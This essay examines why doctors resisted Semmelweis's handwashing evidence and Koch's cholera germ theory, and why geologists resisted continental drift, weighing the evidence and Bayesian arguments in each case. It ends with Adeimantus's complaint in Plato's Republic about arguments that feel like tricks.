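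Most doctors blamed epidemics on some influence in the air, the weather or the ground. Semmelweis replied that the two clinics shared the same air. *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* (Scholl, 2012) explains that this did not rule out the atmosphere, because it might do harm only where some local condition helped it. Eduard Lumpe, who had worked in the hospital and later criticized Semmelweis, held a view of this kind. So Semmelweis also compared the same months in different years. In the doctors' clinic, 20.84% of patients died in January 1842 and 3.21% in January 1847, and every other month had also had good and bad years.

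Semmelweis also considered local explanations. Overcrowding did not fit, since the midwives' clinic was the more crowded of the two. Some people thought the priest who walked through the doctors' clinic, ringing a bell on his way to the dying, was frightening the women to death. According to Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, Semmelweis had him drop the bell and take another route, which changed nothing. Semmelweis delivered women on their sides, as the midwives did, and that didn't help either. The hospital had also made the two clinics exchange wards, and the deaths had moved with the doctors to the midwives' old rooms.

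Some patterns didn't fit any of the explanations. Women who gave birth in the street on the way to the hospital rarely fell ill. Women in the doctors' clinic whose labour lasted more than a day almost always fell ill, while equally long labours in the midwives' clinic were harmless.

### The death of Kolletschka

In March 1847 Semmelweis came back from a holiday in Venice to find that his friend Jakob Kolletschka, the professor of forensic medicine, had died after a student pricked his finger with a knife during an autopsy. Kolletschka's own autopsy showed the same inflammations that Semmelweis had seen in hundreds of dead mothers and in their newborn babies.

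Semmelweis reasoned that if Kolletschka and the women had the same disease, it probably had the same cause. Matter from the corpse had entered Kolletschka's blood through the cut. Doctors and students went from the autopsy room to the labour ward and examined women internally, with hands that still smelled of corpses after washing with soap. Student midwives did no autopsies. If something on the hands was causing the deaths, destroying it should reduce them.

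In the middle of May 1847 he began to make everyone wash in a chlorine solution before entering the labour ward. His tables give these deaths and births:

| Period | Doctors' clinic | Midwives' clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–1846 | 1,989 of 20,042 (9.92%) | 691 of 17,791 (3.88%) |
| 1846 alone | 459 of 4,010 (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1847 | 176 of 3,490 (5.0%) | 32 of 3,306 (1.0%) |
| June–December 1847 | 56 of 1,841 (3.04%) | not given separately |
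| 1848 | 45 of 3,556 (1.27%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.34%) |

The book gives the midwives' six-year average as 3.38%, but its own totals work out to 3.88%. Semmelweis's figures also don't support his claim that the doctors' clinic did better than the midwives' in the last seven months of 1847, because the midwives lost only about 1% of their patients that year. The doctors caught up in 1848.

Semmelweis changed his rules after two setbacks in the autumn of 1847. In October, doctors began their rounds with a woman who had a discharging cancer of the womb, and washed only with soap before going on to the next beds. Eleven of the twelve women then in labour died. He concluded that matter from living bodies could also cause the fever, and ordered doctors to wash with chlorine between such examinations too. In November, nearly everyone in one room died after he admitted a woman with a diseased, discharging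 knee. He decided that this time the air had carried the decaying matter.

### Three claims that people run together

Semmelweis believed that particles of decaying animal matter entered the blood and made it break down. He did not describe them as alive or able to multiply, though later admirers often credit him with discovering germs. About thirty years after his work, Louis Pasteur grew the responsible bacterium, a streptococcus, from a patient's blood.

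| Claim | Was it true? | Did Semmelweis hold it? | What did his critics say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing hands in chlorine saves lives | Yes | Yes | Some put the fall in deaths down to chance, while others washed |
| Decaying animal matter causes every case of childbed fever | No | Yes | Nearly all who replied rejected or misunderstood it |
| Living germs cause the disease | Yes | No | It was not yet the issue |

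Semmelweis's claim about decaying matter was close enough to the truth to be useful, because such matter carries bacteria and removing it removed them too. But the claim was wrong about what killed patients, and he insisted that it held "without the exception of a single case", as Sinclair (1909) translates him in *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine*.

Jadraque and Carter (2017) show in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant* that by 1861 Semmelweis had defined childbed fever as a fever caused by absorbing decaying animal matter. Doctors of the time defined diseases by their symptoms or by what they found at autopsy, and they expected one disease to have many possible causes. One early critic called Semmelweis's solution a verbal trick. The critic felt tricked by a man who was right about washing, but he also had a point, because nobody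 can discover the cause of a disease by defining the disease as whatever has that cause.

Carl Braun, who succeeded Semmelweis as assistant in 1849, attacked his theory for years. Braun listed thirty possible causes of childbed fever and put infection from corpses at number 28, but gave it almost a third of his discussion. Semmelweis accused him of dropping the chlorine washing, but Braun said he had kept it and had brought it into the midwives' clinic as well. Jadraque and Carter tested this by comparing death rates. Under Braun, from April 1849 to the end of 1853, the doctors' clinic had 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's average rate. A return to the rate of 1846 would have meant about 2,200 more. They conclude that the washing probably continued and that the opposition did not come from doubt about whether it worked.

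That conclusion is a little too strong. Lynøe and colleagues report that mortality in the clinic reached 9.1% in 1854, the year after Jadraque and Carter's figures end, and describe the later washing as half-hearted. Some of Semmelweis's opponents certainly doubted that washing worked. But Braun shows that a doctor could adopt the practice and reject the theory, and Lynøe and colleagues say that many clinics in Europe did the same.

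Surprising truths often come mixed with error in this way, because the person who first notices something rarely has the correct explanation for it. Some of what Semmelweis said about childbed fever was false, but a doctor who rejected all of it would have let women die.

### Reasons to doubt the washing

The strongest objection to the claim that handwashing prevented childbed fever was that deaths from the disease rose and fell anyway. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) translates an 1850 editorial from the *Gazette médicale de Paris*. Its writer accepted that mortality fell when the washing began but denied that this showed washing was the cause, asking, "Who is not familiar with the capricious and singular fluctuations of epidemics"? Johann Klein, the professor in charge of the doctors' clinic, rejected the evidence for the same reason. So did Carl Levy, a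 professor in Copenhagen, who also thought the traces of matter under a doctor's fingernails were too small to kill anyone.

Some figures in Semmelweis's own tables support these doubters. Across the whole hospital, mortality fell from 8.12% in 1826 to 2.15% in 1827 without chlorine. In January, February and March 1847, before anyone in the doctors' clinic washed in chlorine, the monthly rate was already below 4%. The rate averaged 3.04% over the first seven months of washing, which is hardly better.

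Semmelweis could explain the fall in deaths that winter. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the monthly figures and found that the death rate was 11.3% up to October 1846 and 4.9% from November to March. During those five months another doctor, Breit, was the assistant, and he and his students rarely did autopsies, whereas Semmelweis did many. In April 1847, Semmelweis's first full month back, 57 of 312 women died. The winter figures therefore support his theory, but readers could see this only if they knew who was doing autopsies and when, which the first report of his results didn't explain.

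By the end of 1848 the evidence was much better. The hospital's overall mortality that year, 1.28%, was its lowest since 1822, the year before it began teaching with corpses. The midwives' clinic, where nobody washed in chlorine, served as a rough control. Mortality there also fell, from an average of 3.88% to 1.34%, so the critics were probably right that part of the improvement had some other cause. But a general decline in deaths can't explain why the gap of about six percentage points between the clinics disappeared.

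A modern statistician would still question some of Semmelweis's evidence. Lynøe and colleagues call the alternating admissions almost a randomised trial. Stang and colleagues are more cautious because the doctors' clinic had such a bad reputation that women tried to avoid its admission days. Healthier women were probably better able to do so, which would have left the doctors with sicker patients. Semmelweis was also at least partly wrong about crowding, since Stang and colleagues found higher mortality in busier months in the data that transfers of sick women did not distort. They confirmed, however, that transfers can't explain the fall in deaths. To hide a death rate like that of 1846, the clinic would have had to transfer about 360 dying women in 1848.

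Semmelweis experimented on rabbits to show that chance was not responsible. In 1849 he put infected matter into nine that had just given birth, and seven developed changes like those in the dead mothers. The next summer's results were ambiguous, and the professor who ran those experiments advised him to go back to the clinical trial. He couldn't, because Klein had not renewed his appointment.

### Rival theories, late publication and guilt

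The older theories also explained some of the evidence. Stang and colleagues estimate that childbed fever in the doctors' clinic was twice as deadly at its winter peak, around the middle of December, as at its summer low, as a theory of bad weather and stale air would predict. To explain this pattern, Semmelweis had to point out that more students attended in winter, and that they practised surgery on corpses before the afternoon ward round, not after it. The belief that filth and foul air breed disease also led reformers to drain and clean cities, which improved people's health, though the reformers were partly wrong about why. Accepting Semmelweis's explanation meant giving up these theories without a worked-out replacement.

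Semmelweis was also slow to make his case. His friend Ferdinand von Hebra announced the discovery in a Vienna medical journal in December 1847. Kadar and Croft show that Hebra made the effect look larger than it was by comparing the summer and autumn with April and May, two of the worst months. Lynøe and colleagues think this early report did lasting damage, because the autumn deaths made seven months of washing look unimpressive. Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who had watched the washing begin, published the much better figures for 1848 in April 1849, although Lynøe and colleagues mistakenly say they stayed unpublished until 1861. Semmelweis himself gave no public account until a lecture in May 1850, and his book, which was long, repetitive and abusive towards his critics, did not appear until 1861.

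Semmelweis's theory also implied that doctors had killed thousands of women who would have survived if they had given birth with midwives, or even in the street. He included himself, writing that only God knew how many patients had gone to an early grave because of him. Lynøe and colleagues think this accusation did more than his single-cause theory to turn doctors against him. That motive is plausible but hard to find in what his critics wrote, because people seldom admit in print that they find a claim too painful to believe.

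Hospital politics also played a part. In 1848, a year of revolutions across Europe, the younger professors in Vienna were trying to take power from Klein's generation, and Jadraque and Carter argue that they used Semmelweis's success against Klein. One of them, Josef Skoda, persuaded the faculty to set up a commission to compare the monthly number of sick women with students' work in the autopsy room. Klein protested at being left off the commission, and the ministry stopped the inquiry. Klein had a respectable reason to doubt that the washing worked, but he helped prevent a test of that doubt.

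### Was the resistance reasonable?

In her 2013 paper *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, the philosopher Dana Tulodziecki argues that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner everyone assumes, so his colleagues' refusal to follow him needs no special explanation. Philosophers of science have used him as a model of good reasoning since Carl Hempel put him in a textbook in 1966, which makes his rejection seem puzzling and prejudice seem an obvious explanation.

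Kadar and Croft dispute her history. They say she holds that doctors rejected his final theory because he had already twice announced the only cause of the disease and been wrong. They reply that he never published those earlier versions. In their view his theory did not change, though he came to recognise more sources of the decaying matter. They seem to be right about the sequence of publications. But the objection they found, that one event can follow another without being caused by it, supports her wider case because it is a good one that a statistics teacher would raise today.

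The reception was also less hostile than the legend suggests. Doctors in Britain already thought that childbed fever was contagious, and some washed their hands for that reason. Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen had suspected as early as 1795 that birth attendants carried it, as had Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston in 1843. A short notice from 1852, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, called Semmelweis's testimony overwhelming and credited him with proving that attendants carry the disease from patient to patient. That was only part of his view, but it is the part that has held up best.

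How reasonable the resistance was therefore depends on the date and the claim. It was fair to doubt that washing worked in early 1848, when doctors elsewhere had only Hebra's announcement. That doubt was much harder to justify after Wieger's figures appeared, though someone who had watched epidemics come and go for decades could still justify it. Doubting that the disease had a single cause was reasonable throughout. So only the claim about washing counts as a surprising truth, and only from about 1849, when good evidence for it was in print.

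### Pettenkofer drinks the cholera

Disbelief was even more stubborn over cholera, which spreads mainly through water. John Snow, a London doctor, argued in the 1850s that people caught it by drinking contaminated water, and in 1884 the German doctor Robert Koch identified the bacterium. Max von Pettenkofer of Munich did not accept that the bacterium alone could cause the disease.

Pettenkofer founded scientific hygiene as a discipline in Munich, which LMU's *The father of hygiene* (2018) describes as having been one of the filthiest cities in Germany. He thought cholera outbreaks depended far more on local soil and groundwater than on the bacterium. In the autumn of 1892 cholera killed more than 8,000 people in Hamburg, and Koch's followers blamed the city's water. On 7 October Pettenkofer, aged 73, drank a culture of the bacteria in front of witnesses. CHISE's *Max Joseph von Pettenkofer*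 reports that he also took bicarbonate of soda, because Koch had suggested that stomach acid might kill the bacteria.

He had diarrhoea and other mild symptoms for nearly a week, and his stools were full of the bacteria. He denied that this was cholera, but the modern view is that it was a mild case.

The experiment could not settle the matter because both sides expected roughly what happened. Pettenkofer thought the bacteria would be fairly harmless without the right local conditions. Koch's theory did not require everyone who swallowed them to fall seriously ill, and most people who catch cholera have mild symptoms or none. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that each drinker had a one in five chance of severe illness if the germ theory was true and no chance if Pettenkofer's was. One drinker escaping severe illness would then be 0.8 times as likely under the germ theory as under Pettenkofer's.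 By Bayes' rule, someone who had thought the two theories equally likely should lower the germ theory's probability only from 50% to about 44%. Ten drinkers with no severe case would be much stronger evidence against the germ theory, because the chance of that would be only about 11% (0.8¹⁰) if it were true.

Friedrich Löffler, a pupil of Koch, made the same point without calculations. Stricker, a writer of the time, quotes him as saying that if more professors had tried the experiment, some would probably have become gravely ill or died. A few of Pettenkofer's pupils did repeat it. Two reacted severely, but nobody died, so these results did not end the argument either.

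The two sides also defined cholera differently. Koch's followers defined it by its cause, so they counted diarrhoea in a man whose gut was full of cholera bacteria as a case. Pettenkofer went by the symptoms, and his were too mild. Semmelweis's definition of childbed fever by its cause had led to the same dispute, but Koch's followers could point to a visible, living organism.

Pettenkofer was partly right, because swallowing a germ does not guarantee illness. People differ in their resistance, and the dose matters. The historian Mendelsohn observes that everyone, including Koch, accepted that Pettenkofer had survived swallowing the bacterium and had to explain how. Pettenkofer's mistake was to reject the bacterium's central role because it did not explain everything. Semmelweis made the opposite mistake by insisting that one cause explained everything.

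### What changed minds

Doctors do not seem to have accepted washing because the evidence for it improved. The figures for 1848 covered more than 3,500 births, and most doctors ignored them or explained them away. Joseph Lister, a British surgeon, reported in 1870 on 75 operations, compared them with earlier ones, and won fairly quick acceptance for his antiseptic methods. Lynøe and colleagues suggest several reasons. Lister came after Pasteur's proposal that microorganisms cause disease, so there was already an explanation for his results. He sprayed the air above the wound, which also suited people who still believed that bad air caused disease. And a surgeon could adopt the spray without admitting that his own hands had killed anyone. Lerner notes in *Searching for Semmelweis* that Lister said Semmelweis's work had not influenced him.

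Through the 1870s and 1880s researchers linked one disease after another to its own microbe, including anthrax, tuberculosis and diphtheria. They could see the organisms, grow them and infect animals with them, which made the evidence much harder to dismiss as the ups and downs of an epidemic. Even Braun had advised his assistant Carl Mayrhofer in 1862 to study airborne organisms as a possible source of childbed fever. For cholera, the Hamburg epidemic allowed a comparison as clear as the one between the two clinics. Neighbouring Altona drew its water from the same river but filtered it through sand, and it largely escaped the disease. This evidence does not show whether the older doctors changed their minds or simply retired.

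If someone had run a reflection test on Klein in Vienna in 1850, after Semmelweis's lecture, it would have labelled a sound argument an exploit, because Klein had had three years to think about the washing and still rejected the argument for it. Braun's answer would have been harder to score, because he was willing to wash his hands but didn't believe the argument. Nearly every doctor in the room would have rejected Semmelweis's claim that the disease had a single cause. That claim was false, but the test would still have been wrong to label it an exploit, because Semmelweis believed it and gave his reasons openly.

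By 1890 most obstetricians would have approved of washing, so under the reflection test the same mortality tables that counted as manipulation in 1850 would no longer have done so. Pettenkofer would still have rejected Koch's theory, and he did not change his mind even after drinking a cholera culture two years later. Under idealised reflection, doctors would have approved of washing in 1850 too, but to work that out, someone in Vienna would have needed to know about a bacterium that Pasteur had not yet grown.

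## Why did geologists resist continental drift for half a century?

In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed the theory of continental drift, which holds that the continents move slowly over the Earth's surface. Most geologists rejected it until the 1960s, when new measurements persuaded most of them within a few years. Until then, the geologists debating the theory, like the doctors in Vienna, had lacked their best evidence, which in this case was on the ocean floor.

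Wegener correctly argued that the continents had moved, but he was wrong about how. Semmelweis had also claimed too much for the cause he proposed, but Wegener's mistakes hurt him more because critics could calculate that the movement he described was impossible.

### What Wegener claimed

Geologists already had two main theories about continents and oceans. The Austrian Eduard Suess compared the Earth to a drying apple. As it cooled, it shrank, its crust wrinkled into mountains, and large areas collapsed, so land could become sea floor and vice versa. The American James Dwight Dana held that continents and oceans had kept their places since the planet first cooled. Šešelja's *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach* explains that Dana's theory did not account for the similar fossils and living species on opposite sides of an ocean. Suess could say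 that a lost continent had once joined the two sides before sinking.

Oreskes's *Continental Drift* describes three findings that had undermined Suess's theory by the early twentieth century. Geologists who mapped the Alps and the Appalachians found that folding had shortened the rock layers by hundreds of miles, which would require the Earth to have shrunk by an impossible amount. Physicists discovered that radioactive rocks give off heat, so the Earth might not be cooling steadily. Surveyors found that mountains float on denser material below, as icebergs float in water, a balance geologists call isostasy.

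Wegener based his argument on isostasy. In a passage that Scientific American quotes, he starts from the evidence that land once connected South America and Africa. He reasons that either a continent between them sank or the two moved apart. Since a continent is lighter than the material it rests on, it can't sink, so they must have moved apart.

He also had other evidence, such as the coastlines on the two sides of the Atlantic, which look like pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, and the mountain chains and coal basins that seem to continue from one side to the other. The traces of old climates were perhaps his best evidence. An ice age that peaked about 280 million years ago left marks over almost half the Earth, including some of the hottest deserts. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, these marks clustered around the South Pole on Wegener's map of the joined continents,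 which impressed even his critics.

### Weak forces and a speeding Greenland

Wegener pictured the continents as blocks of light rock, partly sunk in a heavier layer that also formed the ocean floor. He thought they pushed through this layer as icebergs push through the sea.

Wegener needed forces that pushed continents west and towards the equator. *Drift Mechanisms in the 1920s* explains that he needed these directions because of where mountains lie. The Rockies and the Andes follow the western edges of the Americas, while the Alps and the Himalayas lie on the sides of Europe and Asia that face the equator. If a continent crumples at its front as it moves, the continents must be moving west and towards the equator. For the westward push, Wegener proposed the tidal pull of the sun and moon. For the push towards the equator, he proposed the "pole-flight force", a slight force that the Earth's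 rotation exerts on floating blocks. Both forces exist but are tiny. The moon's tidal pull on a rock at the Earth's surface is roughly a ten-millionth of the rock's weight.

Wegener also thought that survey measurements showed a continent moving. He compared old measurements of Greenland's longitude and calculated that it was drifting west by about 20 metres a year. For a while, newer work seemed to support him. *Wegener Theory*, a 1934 newspaper article, reported that a surveyor named Jelstrup had found a shift of 615 metres between 1870 and 1932, or about ten metres a year. The article presented this as proof beyond doubt that Greenland was moving.

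The Danish Geodetic Survey measured the longitude of a pillar on Greenland's west coast in 1927 and again in 1936, with a first-class instrument, and got practically the same result. At the rate Wegener proposed, the pillar should have moved 180 metres. *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland* quotes the survey's director, who blamed the apparent drift on errors in the old observations.

Oreskes gives the average speed of the moving plates as 3 to 10 centimetres a year, so Wegener's figure was at least 200 times too high. At 10 centimetres a year, the Danish pillar would have moved less than a metre in nine years, probably too little for the astronomers to detect. So the survey refuted Wegener's rate but did not test whether Greenland moved at all. The episode also shows that external checks can mislead, since a bad measurement first seemed to prove a true theory and a better one then seemed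 to refute it.

### The case against drift

Harold Jeffreys, an English geophysicist, made the most damaging objection in a 1924 book about the Earth. According to Fano and Macchia's *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, he needed only a few calculations to show that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak to move continents. He also argued that nothing could plough through the mantle, the thick layer below the crust, however long it pushed, because earthquake waves travel through the mantle as they would through a stiff solid.

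Wegener's account of mountains made this worse. It required the ocean floor to be soft enough to let a continent through, yet hard enough to crumple the continent's front edge into the Andes. Jeffreys was right to reject this account, and geologists have never gone back to it.

The fossils had another possible explanation. In April 1931 Charles Schuchert, an American palaeontologist, asked the geologist Bailey Willis to help him show how land bridges between continents could have formed and then sunk. Their answer, published in 1933, was that narrow strips of land, like the one that joins North and South America today, had risen when mountains formed and later subsided. Animals and plants could have spread along these strips as well as across a lost continent. Because such strips exist today, the proposal also seemed much less drastic than moving continents.

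Wegener had already objected that a land bridge would consist of rock too light to sink into the ocean floor. Oreskes calls the land-bridge explanation patently ad hoc, because nobody had evidence for the bridges except the fossils they were supposed to explain. Many geologists accepted it anyway, and drift lost one of its main supports in North America.

American opponents had first set out their case together at a 1926 symposium of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists in New York. The resulting book, *Theory of Continental Drift* (van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis and colleagues, 1928), had 14 contributors, including Wegener and several others who thought that continents moved. Rollin Chamberlin, a geologist at Chicago, listed eighteen objections. Schuchert (1928), in *The Hypothesis of Continental Displacement*, tried fitting the continents together and found gaps of up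 to 1,500 miles. If Newfoundland touched Ireland and the eastern tip of Brazil fitted into the African coast, Central America ended up 1,200 miles from South America.

Historians often treat the 1926 symposium as the moment when Americans turned against Wegener. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this, arguing that American geologists had already discussed drift at length and that its papers were not strong enough to justify rejecting every version of the theory. The article gives more weight to the printed volume and credits Willis and Schuchert with the final blow.

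### Why Americans resisted more than Europeans

Jeffreys's calculations can't explain why Americans were more hostile to drift than Europeans, because the physics was the same on both sides of the Atlantic. Oreskes attributes the difference to how American geologists thought they ought to work, and gives three reasons.

Many of them had learned a method that Thomas Chamberlin, Rollin's father, called multiple working hypotheses. A good geologist kept several explanations in mind, collected observations, and weighed each explanation against them. To these geologists, Wegener seemed to have started with one grand theory and then looked for support. Oreskes thinks Americans also associated good science with democracy, so a theory that explained everything at once looked autocratic to them.

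Drift also conflicted with the American version of isostasy. John Henry Pratt had explained mountains by density, with high ground standing high because the rock under it is lighter. George Airy had explained them by thickness, with mountains floating on deep roots. The American surveyors John Hayford and William Bowie assumed Pratt's version and predicted the effects of isostasy across the United States very precisely. But colliding continents would squeeze and thicken the crust, which Airy's version allowed and Pratt's did not. The surveyors rejected drift rather than give up a model that had worked so well for them.

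The remaining reason was uniformitarianism, the principle that geologists should explain the past by what they can observe in the present. They used it to infer old climates from fossils, for example by taking tropical animals as a sign of tropical latitudes. If continents had moved, ocean currents and climates would have changed with them, and such inferences would be much less reliable.

Fano and Macchia accept most of this as history but don't think it excuses anyone. Even if Pratt's model fit the American measurements, Airy's could still be right. They also cite the philosopher Ronald Giere, who doubted that method had much to do with the resistance to drift. Rollin Chamberlin's father had devised a method that required weighing moving and fixed continents evenly, but Rollin didn't do so, and he seemed more concerned with defending his father's theory of how the Earth formed. Schuchert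 and Willis also started from the conclusion they wanted to support, which is what Americans criticized Wegener for doing. So Americans probably applied their method more strictly to a foreign theory than to their own.

Some Americans did defend drift. Reginald Daly of Harvard proposed in the 1920s that continents slid downhill over a glassy layer. He urged his colleagues to take up the question, but few did.

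### Convection and the magnetic sea floor

At the end of the 1920s, the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested a much better cause of drift. Radioactive heat would make the mantle circulate very slowly, and the currents would carry the continents along. He also answered the argument from earthquake waves by pointing out that a material can be rigid when shaken quickly and still flow when pushed for millions of years. Geologists already knew that Scandinavia was rising after losing the weight of its glaciers, so the rock below it must be flowing. Holmes's papers were widely read, but American opposition continued. In 1937 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a long survey of the geological evidence, which had little effect in North America either.

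British physicists reopened the question in the 1950s by studying magnetism in old rocks. Many rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form. The field is level at the equator and points straight down or up at the poles, and in between its angle depends on latitude:

tan(angle of the field) = 2 × tan(latitude)

A rock that formed at 30 degrees latitude should record a magnetic angle of about 49 degrees. If a rock near the equator today records that angle, either the rock or the magnetic pole has moved. Patrick Blackett's group in London and Keith Runcorn's in Cambridge, later in Newcastle, found many such mismatches.

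At first geologists preferred to think that the poles had wandered. Comparing continents can test this, because the Earth has only one magnetic field. If only the poles had moved, the magnetism in rocks of the same age would point to the same old pole on every continent. By the late 1950s, results from India and Australia did not fit this pattern, which meant that the continents had moved relative to each other.

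The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea. He proposed that hot rock rises along ridges in the middle of the oceans, spreads outwards as new sea floor, and sinks again at deep trenches. Continents ride on the moving material and don't have to plough through the ocean floor, so the physical objection that had led geologists to reject Wegener's version no longer applied.

In 1963 the British geophysicists Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently the Canadian Lawrence Morley, saw how to test Hess's proposal. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, and lava records the field's direction as it cools at a ridge. If the sea floor spreads, that lava then moves away on both sides as new lava replaces it, so matching stripes of normal and reversed magnetism should run parallel to the ridge on either side. The age of a stripe and its distance from the ridge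 should also give the speed of spreading. If a stripe's edge is 1 million years old and lies 20 kilometres from the ridge, that side has moved 2 centimetres a year.

The United States Navy had paid for magnetic surveys of the sea floor since the Second World War, so much of the data already existed. By 1966 British and American scientists had confirmed the prediction. In 1967 and 1968 Daniel McKenzie and Robert Parker in California, and Jason Morgan at Princeton, showed that the Earth's surface consists of rigid plates whose motions are rotations on a sphere. This theory, plate tectonics, was the common framework of the earth sciences by the early 1970s.

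### What changed geologists' minds?

Oreskes rejects the usual explanation, repeated in Physics Today's *Continental drift* (2016), that geologists resisted the theory because nobody could explain what moved the continents. Several people had offered mechanisms in the 1920s, and Holmes's was close to the one geologists accept today. McKenzie, Parker and Morgan later described how the plates moved without settling what drove them.

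A mechanism still mattered in a weaker sense. In *In Defence of Rationalist Accounts of the Continental Drift Debate*, Weber and Šešelja point out that Holmes had little evidence for his model when he proposed it, and stress that the theory geologists accepted in the 1960s was not Wegener's original one. Someone who had rejected the iceberg picture in 1925 could therefore accept spreading sea floors in 1966 without admitting that the earlier rejection was a mistake.

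The new evidence seems to have mattered most, because its timing fits. Wegener's kind of evidence had been available for decades and still left careful people unsure. In August 1967 more than a hundred geologists met at Gander, Newfoundland, to compare the rocks on the two sides of the North Atlantic. *Geology along the North Atlantic* reports their informal conclusion that the rocks did not prove drift, though most of them supported it. The magnetic stripes, by contrast, gave a detailed prediction that could have failed, and nobody had to judge whether two fossils or two coastlines were similar enough.

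Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, considers this account too simple. He argues that the debate was between two camps with different ways of understanding nature, and that the camp that believed the continents moved won once its members held the important university posts. In a later reply, he lists people the evidence did not convince. Distinguished scientists rejected Hess's theory at a 1964 Royal Society symposium, and one author wrote in 1972 that "the continents have almost certainly not moved with respect to each other". A survey of geologists published in 1978 found that whether they accepted the theory had little to do with how well they knew the literature.

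The survey suggests that not every geologist weighed the evidence personally. Many probably trusted colleagues who had, which is reasonable if those colleagues were competent. But the symposium took place before scientists had confirmed the stripes, and a few holdouts in 1972 are compatible with everyone else changing their minds quickly. Pellegrini also dates the takeover of university posts to around the 1970s, which is too late to explain why so many geologists changed their minds in the late 1960s. This one case can't show whether older scientists generally resist new ideas.

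### Was the rejection reasonable?

Fano and Macchia try to settle the question with Bayes' rule. They ask what a reasonable geologist in the 1930s should have believed, and start by giving drift only a 5% chance, because it was so speculative. Then they estimate how likely each piece of evidence was if the continents had moved and if they had not:

| Evidence | If the continents moved | If they did not |
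|---|---|---|
| Traces of old climates | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Matching fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fit of the coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| No direct measurement of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| American data that fit Pratt's model | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Multiplying each column shows that the evidence was 81 times as likely if the continents had moved than if they had not. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19, and the evidence raises these to 81 to 19, or a chance of 81%. Fano and Macchia conclude that it was not rational to reject drift in the 1930s.

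The result depends heavily on the probabilities, which Fano and Macchia chose decades after the question was settled. They put the probability of matching fossils without drift at only 0.1 because they consider land bridges ad hoc. A geologist who thought the bridges plausible might have said 0.5, which would lower the result from 81% to 46%. Multiplying the probabilities also treats the pieces of evidence as independent, though Fano and Macchia concede that they are not completely so. The calculation does show that drift deserved much more than the scorn it got, but not that every geologist who doubted it was unreasonable.

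In a chapter written with the philosopher Erik Weber, Šešelja avoids the need for a single number by separating two decisions, a distinction that comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, while pursuing one means working on it because it might turn out to be true. A scientist can consistently pursue a theory without accepting it. Most historians and philosophers agree that geologists were right not to accept Wegener's theory when he first published it, but Šešelja and Weber argue that dismissing it as not worth pursuing was irrational.

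They judge whether a theory is worth pursuing by its promise. It should explain important facts that its rivals can't, connect with other established knowledge, offer some way of working on its own problems, and make progress over time. Drift explained the fossils and the old climates. Holmes connected it with radioactivity, and his model gave researchers something to look for inside the Earth. In the early 1930s the Dutch geologist Felix Vening Meinesz and two Americans, one of them Harry Hess, made expeditions relevant to this question. Vening Meinesz concluded that "there can be no doubt that convection currents must develop". In the 1940s hardly anyone worked on drift, and the theory stopped improving.

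A young American geologist with a career to protect could still have had good reasons to work on something other than drift. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer say in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that pursuing something is rational for someone if and only if it serves a given set of goals, so what is rational can differ between a person and a whole profession. A profession that wanted to know how mountains form had much less excuse for leaving drift to a handful of people.

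### Disbelief without suspicion

Chester Longwell, a geologist at Yale, rejected moving continents in the 1920s. Yet in 1926 he wrote that the hypothesis in its general form "promises a solution of certain troublesome enigmas" (Oreskes, 2011, *Plate tectonics*). He thought that Wegener was probably wrong but that the idea had some merit. A reflection test records only the rejection, so it would classify Wegener's argument as an exploit because Longwell disbelieved it, even though his words fairly describe an honest argument that has not yet succeeded.

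Other critics came close to accusing Wegener of a trick. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* quotes Philip Lake, who wrote in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause". Lake added that Wegener was a skilful advocate with an interesting case. According to The Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016), Willis also called Wegener an advocate and not an impartial investigator.

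The charge that Wegener misled his readers deserves an answer, because people can mislead with true facts by leaving out others. He was too ready to believe the Greenland figures. But a critic has to show what he hid or distorted, and disbelief is not evidence of either. Wegener published his measurements and the forces he proposed, so Jeffreys and the Danish surveyors could check them and find the mistakes.

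The suspicion could also discourage further inquiry in a way that plain disbelief did not. Longwell could doubt drift and still see a reason for somebody to look into it. But a reader who had decided that Wegener was merely a clever advocate had a reason to stop reading, and to discount the next book on the subject, du Toit's, published in 1937.

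## Why can a correct argument feel like a trick?

Some of Wegener's critics called him an advocate because they suspected that he argued more skilfully than his evidence justified. That suspicion is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates argues that philosophers should govern cities. Adeimantus, Plato's brother, replies that nobody can answer Socrates, but that his listeners feel he leads them slightly astray at each question because they are less practised at this kind of argument. They think these small errors add up until he has overturned everything they believed. Like weak draughts players shut in by a better one, they have no move left, but they still think they were right.

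Besides the feeling of being outplayed, Adeimantus raises a factual claim. He says that people who keep studying philosophy into middle age mostly turn into cranks or rogues, and that even the best of them are no use to their city. Socrates answers only this claim. He agrees with it, and compares the city to a ship on which the sailors fight over the helm and call the one man who studies the stars a babbler. Good philosophers are useless, he says, because nobody makes use of them. Whether or not that is a good answer, two people can discuss a claim about the world, while a feeling of being outplayed gives them nothing to discuss until somebody points to a step in the argument.

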